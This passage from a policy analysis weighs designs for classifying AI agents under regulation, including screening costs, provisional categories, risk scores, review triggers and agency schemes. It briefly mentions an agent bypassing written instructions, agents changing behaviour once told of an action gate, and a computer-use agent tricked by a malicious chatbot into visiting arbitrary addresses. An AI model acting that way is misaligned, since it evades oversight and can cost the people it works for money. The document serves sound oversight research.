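Measurements can reveal a gap in a classification scheme only after enough cases have accumulated. Until then, the scheme's design determines how much scrutiny a new kind of system gets. Regulators in other fields have used some of the designs below for decades, while others are only proposals.

### When it pays to examine an unlisted system

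Let *p* be the chance that an unlisted system is hazardous, *H* the harm that a hazardous system would do, *e* the share of that harm that full scrutiny would avert, and *c* the cost of full scrutiny. Examining every unlisted system pays if

*p* × *H* × *e* > *c*

Suppose a hazardous agent would do €20 million of harm, full scrutiny would avert half of it, and scrutiny costs €200,000 per system (all euro figures in this section are invented). The break-even value of *p*, the share of unlisted systems that are hazardous, is 200,000 ÷ (20 million × 0.5) = 2%. A strict default therefore saves more than it costs if more than one unlisted system in 50 is hazardous.

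If *p* is only 1%, full scrutiny of every system costs more than it saves. A legislature could instead require a €10,000 screening that flags 90% of hazardous systems and 10% of harmless ones, and reserve full scrutiny for flagged systems.

| Expected cost per system at *p* = 1% | No scrutiny | Full scrutiny for all | Screening first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | €0 | €0 | €10,000 |
| Full scrutiny | €0 | €200,000 | €21,600 |
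| Remaining harm | €200,000 | €100,000 | €110,000 |
| Total | €200,000 | €300,000 | €141,600 |

The screening flags 10.8% of all systems, made up of 0.9% that are hazardous and 9.9% that are harmless. A flagged system therefore has an 8.3% chance of being hazardous (0.9 ÷ 10.8), which is high enough to justify the cost of full scrutiny. The chance is about 0.1% for a system that passes. Screening averts nearly as much harm as examining every system, at less than a sixth of the cost.

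With these figures, screening is the cheapest of the three options when *p* is between about 0.3% and 15%. This wide range is useful because nobody can know *p* precisely for a new type of system.

A screening designed around familiar hazards might miss the unfamiliar ones it is meant to catch. At a *p* of 1%, it is still better than no scrutiny if it catches more than about 30% of hazardous systems. The calculation also leaves out the value lost when good products arrive late. If waiting costs another €500,000 per system, the break-even for full scrutiny rises from 2% to 7%, and flagged systems would still be above it, but only slightly.

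The share of unlisted systems that are hazardous, *p*, also depends on the rules. If 10 of 1,000 unlisted systems are hazardous, *p* is 1%. If the providers of 100 listed systems, 15 of them hazardous, then rewrite their sales material to get off the list, the unlisted group has 25 hazardous systems among 1,100. That raises *p* to 2.3%, which is above the break-even, although no product has changed. Providers of hazardous systems have the most to gain from leaving the list because they would have to spend the most to comply, so a lenient default can become too lenient over time.

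### A temporary class with a deadline

If a flagged system resembles a listed use, the authority can apply the duties for that use. If it is unfamiliar, nobody knows yet what full scrutiny should test. A provisional category gives such a system its own duties for a limited time while the authority works out what to test.

The entry test should depend on what a system can do, not whether it is new, because sellers have a reason to play down novelty, as they do with medical devices. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an agent as a system that takes in information and acts on its surroundings by itself to reach a goal that someone has set. This definition could be a starting point, since an office agent meets it however it is marketed. But many harmless agents meet it too, so the test would need a further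 condition, such as the power to spend money, delete records or write to outsiders without approval for each action.

The interim duties should limit damage and produce evidence, through measures such as logs, near-miss reports, spending caps, and gradual release. GovTech, the Singaporean agency that builds digital government services, took a similar approach with its own coding agents, according to a case study in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). From October 2025, it limited two agents to its own staff, kept them off critical systems, and blocked connections to outside tool servers. Meanwhile, it built central logging and tested its controls, and it is now widening access in steps. The case study does not compare this with an unrestricted release, so it is unclear how much harm the limits prevented.

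The law must also specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. If the system automatically becomes low-risk, an overloaded authority will let unexamined systems through. If all the interim duties continue, providers bear the burden of the delay and the temporary class becomes permanent. One compromise would be to lift the burdensome limits at the deadline but keep requiring logging and incident reports until the authority decides.

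Backlogs are a serious danger. If 300 systems need a decision each year and the authority makes only 200, 300 systems will be waiting after three years. The authority can avoid this by deciding on types instead of single products. If the 300 systems belong to 20 types, it has 20 decisions to make. Later providers can then use the category each decision creates, as later device makers can after a De Novo request. The first provider of each type would pay most of the cost unless later ones had to reimburse part of it.

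A system would leave the provisional category when the regulator assigned it to an existing category, created a new one for it, or published a finding that it needs no special duties. De Novo requests and the special conditions for aircraft show that regulators can run such procedures, but the provisional category for AI agents is only a proposal. The EU AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities supervise the testing of new systems, but entry is voluntary, so a provider that wants to avoid scrutiny can stay out.

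### Dimensions beneath the categories

A scheme can also score systems on several scales and define its categories as ranges of those scores. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) compares this with body mass index, which doctors calculate from height and weight and use to classify people as overweight above 25 and obese above 30. The categories stay simple, and a regulator can move a threshold without redefining what it measures.

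Engin and Hand propose three dimensions: who makes the decisions, how independently the system works, and how people share responsibility for the outcome. Suppose a hospital introduces a diagnostic tool to advise doctors, and after a year they rarely override it. The tool now makes the decisions in practice, although neither the software nor its intended purpose has changed. Tracking how often doctors override the tool would reveal this change, but a list of uses would still show the tool as advisory.

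Autonomy, reach, reversibility and access are more practical scales for agents. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, includes versions of all four among its risk factors.

| Dimension | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses and carries out every step |
| Reach of actions | Reads a database | Changes the database, or can operate a whole computer |
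| Reversibility | Reschedules an internal meeting | Sends an email to a customer or signs a contract |
| Access | Public information only | Customer data, outside systems, the open web |

The designer then has to combine the scores into a tier. An agent might score 1 out of 3 for autonomy, reach and access, but 3 for reversibility because it makes bank transfers that are hard to undo. Its average is only 1.5 because the three low scores offset the high one. If the highest score sets the tier instead, the agent is placed in the top tier.

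The highest-score rule needs no weights, but it can put many systems in the top tier. If each of four dimensions gave its top score to 10% of systems, independently of the others, 34% of systems would reach the top tier. With twelve dimensions, 72% would. Real scores tend to rise together, so the actual shares would be lower. The Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?*, which promotes the institute's own classification product, describes twelve dimensions and three tiers without explaining how the scores combine. To keep the top tier smaller, a designer could let an extreme score for possible damage place a system there only when the agent can act without approval.

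Ranking agents by a combined score requires weights, which are largely arbitrary. If one agent scores 3 for autonomy and 1 for reversibility, and another scores the opposite, which agent looks worse depends on which dimension's weight is doubled. Engin and Hand acknowledge that a system's position is hard to quantify. They also warn that changing thresholds too often would confuse everyone, so they would keep fixed tiers like those of the AI Act as a baseline. Their examples are illustrations, and they did not test whether the scores predict harm.

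In credit scoring, one of their examples, lenders can adjust their thresholds sensibly because they eventually learn which borrowers repaid. Regulators of agents have no comparable record of outcomes. Until they have one, the best they can do is publish the thresholds and check them against incidents. Lists have arbitrary boundaries too, but a published score at least lets critics see which judgement to dispute.

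IMDA also describes how Dayos, a business automation company, uses such scores. Dayos scored each type of IT request on the severity of a mistake, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically check it. Its agent handles 60% of requests by itself, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent may act only after an engineer approves. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Classifying the actions is a neat solution to the problem of a general-purpose agent, because one agent can work under three sets of rules. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year on licences but no error rates.

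Separate dimensions can also help incident databases. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives each case separate labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed, and the harm. A malicious web page, an unconfirmed payment and a financial loss can therefore each be recorded in their own field. The framework still has a residual category, because one of its ten types of harm, for poor performance and missed opportunities, includes flawed conclusions "not captured by other harm categories".

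### A general clause beside the list

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is the classic economic analysis of how precise a law should be. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles what is allowed before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, leaves much of that decision to a court afterwards. A rule is harder for lawmakers to write than a standard, but easier for everyone else to interpret.

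In Kaplow's analysis, the choice between a precise rule and a general standard depends largely on how often the situation arises. Suppose a rule for one type of agent costs €1 million more to write than a standard, but the standard costs each provider an extra €5,000 in legal advice. The rule is cheaper overall once there are more than 200 providers. A new type of agent may have only five, so the legislature can cover it with a standard at first and add a specific list entry once the type is common.

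A general clause might require a provider to take reasonable steps against any serious harm that its system could foreseeably cause. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation already does something similar for consumer products, requiring them to be safe even where no specific law covers them. The AI Act's preamble calls it a "safety net" for products with AI that is not high-risk. But the regulation protects consumers' health and safety, so it would not help a company whose AI office agent paid a fraudster.

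The clause would create uncertainty, especially for small firms. British courts and advisers spent years on what counted as a psychoactive effect, and "reasonable steps" would be at least as open to dispute. Published examples and binding advance answers from the authority would help. A legislature could also make the clause trigger only the €10,000 screening and reserve fines for providers that skip it, so that a provider that misread the clause in good faith would lose much less. Over time, as Kaplow notes, precedents can turn a standard into something close to a rule.

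Product safety law and other areas of law have long used this design. It is not yet known whether it would catch more of the dangerous agents than a list would.

### Which changes make it a different system

A scheme must also define clearly what it classifies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises providers to begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory is a better unit of classification than the product's name because it changes when the agent gains a new capability, such as when a writing assistant becomes able to make purchases, even if the name stays the same.

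The AI Act's test for changes is of little use for systems outside the high-risk list. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. An unlisted system never had such an assessment, so there is nothing to compare the change with.

IMDA recommends that organisations define in advance what will trigger a review. Its examples are technical changes (such as a new model or tool), changes in the business context, strange behaviour, and new legal requirements. Rewording an instruction might get a light review, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full one.

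Small changes can add up to a large one without ever triggering a review. Suppose a review is required whenever an agent's spending limit rises by more than 25%, and the customer raises it by 20% a month. After a year the limit is almost nine times the original and nobody has reviewed it. Each new version should therefore be compared with the last one that someone assessed, rather than with the previous month's. The Responsible AI Institute describes the same build-up and concludes that changes in capability, rather than a fixed schedule, should trigger reclassification. A yearly check is still worth having, because people can stop supervising an agent without changing any of its settings.

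*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step method for determining how far an organisation can use its existing logs to decide how much new testing a change requires. In the paper's setting, a second model scores the risk of each action an agent proposes, and a "gate" allows or blocks the action.

1. Replay each recorded task under the proposed new gate until the new gate would have decided differently from the old one.
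2. If the two never differ, keep the recorded result. If the new gate would have stopped the task, use the harm recorded up to that point and a value for stopping that the organisation declared beforehand.
3. If the agent would have continued differently, the log cannot show what came next. Restore a saved copy of the system from just before that point and run only the rest.

Zhao and colleagues used a log of 7,200 tasks, in which an agent worked in an isolated computer environment, to test two gates that refuse a risky action and let the agent try again. They counted it as harm when the agent broke a rule of that environment. A gate passed if the harm rate was at most 25% and the agent still completed enough tasks, with an allowance for sampling error.

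| Change | Harm, from the log alone | Harm, after partial reruns | Harm, in live tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Reject |
| Gate 2 | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to decide either case. The partial reruns led to the same decisions as the live tests, and they required about half the agent activity of a live test large enough to decide both cases.

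For a gate that simply stops the agent, the researchers could certify that harm was at most 6.4% when the log recorded the step at which each violation occurred. Without that field, they could only certify that it was at most 15.9%, because they couldn't tell whether the harm came before or after the stop. An authority that requires logs should therefore require them to record when harm occurred, not just whether it did.

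The old log was no use for assessing a new model, which reproduced none of the 99 recorded tasks, so each task would have needed further evidence. Telling the agent about the gate also changed its behaviour. These results come from one family of fairly small models, tested in a computer sandbox and a simulated airline booking service, with agents that were not trying to evade oversight. They still support matching the level of review to the kind of change. Old logs may be enough to assess a stricter stopping rule, but a replacement model needs new tests.

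Providers may object that they replace models every few months, and that repeated reviews would discourage them from installing security fixes. A standard set of tests could address most of this concern. If the new model performs like the old one on these tests, the system keeps its classification, and only a clear difference leads to a full review.

### When the list itself has to change

*A Method for Taxonomy Development and Its Application in Information Systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) gives a widely used procedure for building categories. The designer first chooses a "meta-characteristic", the purpose from which all the categories must follow, and sets conditions for stopping. The designer then either groups real cases or derives categories from theory and checks them against cases, and repeats this until the conditions hold. Two such conditions are that the last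 round added, merged or split nothing, and that no category is empty.

For agents, the meta-characteristic might be how a system can do harm before someone stops it. That would rule out categories based on sales descriptions. Designers can also reopen the taxonomy when new cases mean it no longer meets the stopping conditions. Nickerson and colleagues do not say how many cases that do not fit should trigger this, so any threshold is a judgement.

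Suppose the law requires a review whenever the residual share exceeds 5% in a quarter. With 100 cases a quarter and a true share of 3%, chance alone would trigger a review in about 8% of quarters, and at least once in more than one year in four. Requiring two such quarters in a row would cut false alarms to under 1% of consecutive pairs, but would delay the review by three months. Officials could also keep the share down by forcing cases into named categories. It would be safer to add a second trigger for any single unlisted case above a set level of harm, and to have outsiders recode a random sample of cases.

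Each revision should have its own version, and each record should state which version its coder used. NIST (2026) is doing this with its taxonomy of attacks on AI. The November draft is labelled edition "e2026", adds an index of attacks on agents, and is open for comment until 18 December. Even a change of name can make a data series inconsistent. In October, NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the title of its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), after an executive order required US agencies to use the new term. Older documents still use "AI", so a search for either term alone will miss some of the material.

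A table that matches old names to new ones is enough when a category is renamed, but when a category splits in two, someone has to code the same cases under both schemes. When the United States moved to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, statisticians recoded 1996 deaths under the new rules. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD-9 and ICD-10* (Anderson et al., 2001) found that recoding the same deaths gave about 30% fewer from influenza and pneumonia and about 55% more from Alzheimer's disease. Analysts could then correct for the change when comparing figures from before and after it.

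An incident database could do double coding with little work. Suppose it adds the category "agent" and finds that 24 of 200 randomly chosen old "chatbot" records belong there. Then about 120 of 1,000 such records would belong there, with a likely range of 75 to 165. That estimate is precise enough to show whether a jump in agent incidents is real. Double coding has some of the best evidence of all the designs here.

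### What official schemes for agents do

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is one of several schemes for agents that governments issued in 2026. Singapore launched the first version in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). In May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA released version 1.5, which added two risk factors: the complexity of the system and the use of outside suppliers. IMDA calls its factors "non-exhaustive", so an organisation can score an unfamiliar agent without waiting for it to be added to a list. But the framework is guidance, and the organisation that wants to use the agent does the scoring.

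American agencies have mostly worked on security. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February, promises technical standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity, but sets no risk tiers. NIST also planned overlays, since renamed, which are sets of security controls for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. This is another list, but it sorts systems by how they work, so it covers agents in any sector.

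The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that the most common request to NIST, from Amazon and Microsoft among others, was to extend existing frameworks to agents instead of building a new regime. These companies already comply with the existing frameworks, so extending them would save these companies money. They may also be right that agents share most of their security problems with other software.

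The joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has the broadest definition of an incident. It covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Unlike most reporting laws, it does not require injury or financial loss. The definition would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, but the guidance is voluntary.

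| Scheme | How it sorts | What happens to an unfamiliar agent | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | Open list of risk factors | The organisation scores it like any other | The organisation |
| NIST's overlays | Five kinds of use | It comes under single or multiple agents | The organisation |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's guidance | What the system does | It is covered if it acts autonomously | The organisation |
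| OCC's framework | Illustrative risk tiers | Examiners can consider it under any banking activity | Bank examiners |

The last row is a framework for examiners from OCC (2026), the American regulator of national banks. It names uses such as payments and credit decisions but is expressly not limited to them. It is the only one of the four with outside examiners, though they supervise the bank that uses an agent, not the company that sells it.

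### The office agent under the new scheme

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the office agent with the narrow description ("Books travel and pays approved invoices") is not high-risk. Suppose the EU combined the designs above, using a general clause that triggers screening, scores from 0 to 3, and a rule that the highest score sets the tier.

| Decision | Result | Cost to the provider | Basis for the design |
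|---|---|---|---|
| Does the list name it? | No | €1,000 | Already law |
| Can it act on outsiders without approval for each step? | Yes, so it needs screening | €10,000 | Calculation with assumed figures |
| What are its scores? | Autonomy 2, reach 2, access 2, reversibility 3: provisional category | Part of the screening | In use, but without data on outcomes |
| What must it do for 12 months? | Cap payments at €2,000, keep logs, report near misses, release gradually | €60,000 and some lost sales | Precedents in devices and aircraft; proposed for AI |
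| Does a new model in month eight matter? | Yes: repeat the payment and email tests | €15,000 | One study in simulated settings |
| What happens at the deadline? | New category, "agents with capped payments": keep the cap and logs | €10,000 a year | Precedent in devices; proposed for AI |

The screening would have to include attempts to trick the agent. In tests that Google ran with Singaporean agencies, an agent that operated a computer sometimes followed instructions from a malicious chatbot to visit arbitrary web addresses. An agent with a company card could do more damage if it were tricked in the same way.

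The scheme's first year costs the provider €86,000, compared with €200,000 for full scrutiny and very little under the present rules. A flagged system has an 8.3% chance of being hazardous, so if it could do €20 million of harm, the expected harm is about €1.7 million. The scheme is worth its cost if it averts just over 5% of that. For a small provider whose agent could do at most €500,000 of harm, the expected harm is only about €42,000, so the same duties would cost more than they could save even if they averted all of it. The duties should therefore depend on how much money the agent can move across all its customers.

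The year also produces evidence that would not be available under the present rules. If the agent makes 30,000 payments and none goes to a fraudster, the true fraud rate is very probably below one in 10,000 (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of payments). With a cap of €2,000, the expected loss is at most 20 cents per payment. But the provider changed the model in month eight, and payments by the old model are weak evidence about the new one. If only 10,000 payments came after the change, the limit rises to 60 cents. Both figures depend on fraudsters not getting better at deceiving agents.

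The provider could avoid the provisional category by making a person approve every payment. The payment software would have to enforce this, since IMDA warns that an agent can forget or bypass a written instruction. Approvals would slow the product down for customers, and employees who approve 200 invoices a day may stop reading them. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. If each approval takes two seconds and nobody refuses one, the agent is in practice paying the invoices by itself, and its score should go back up.
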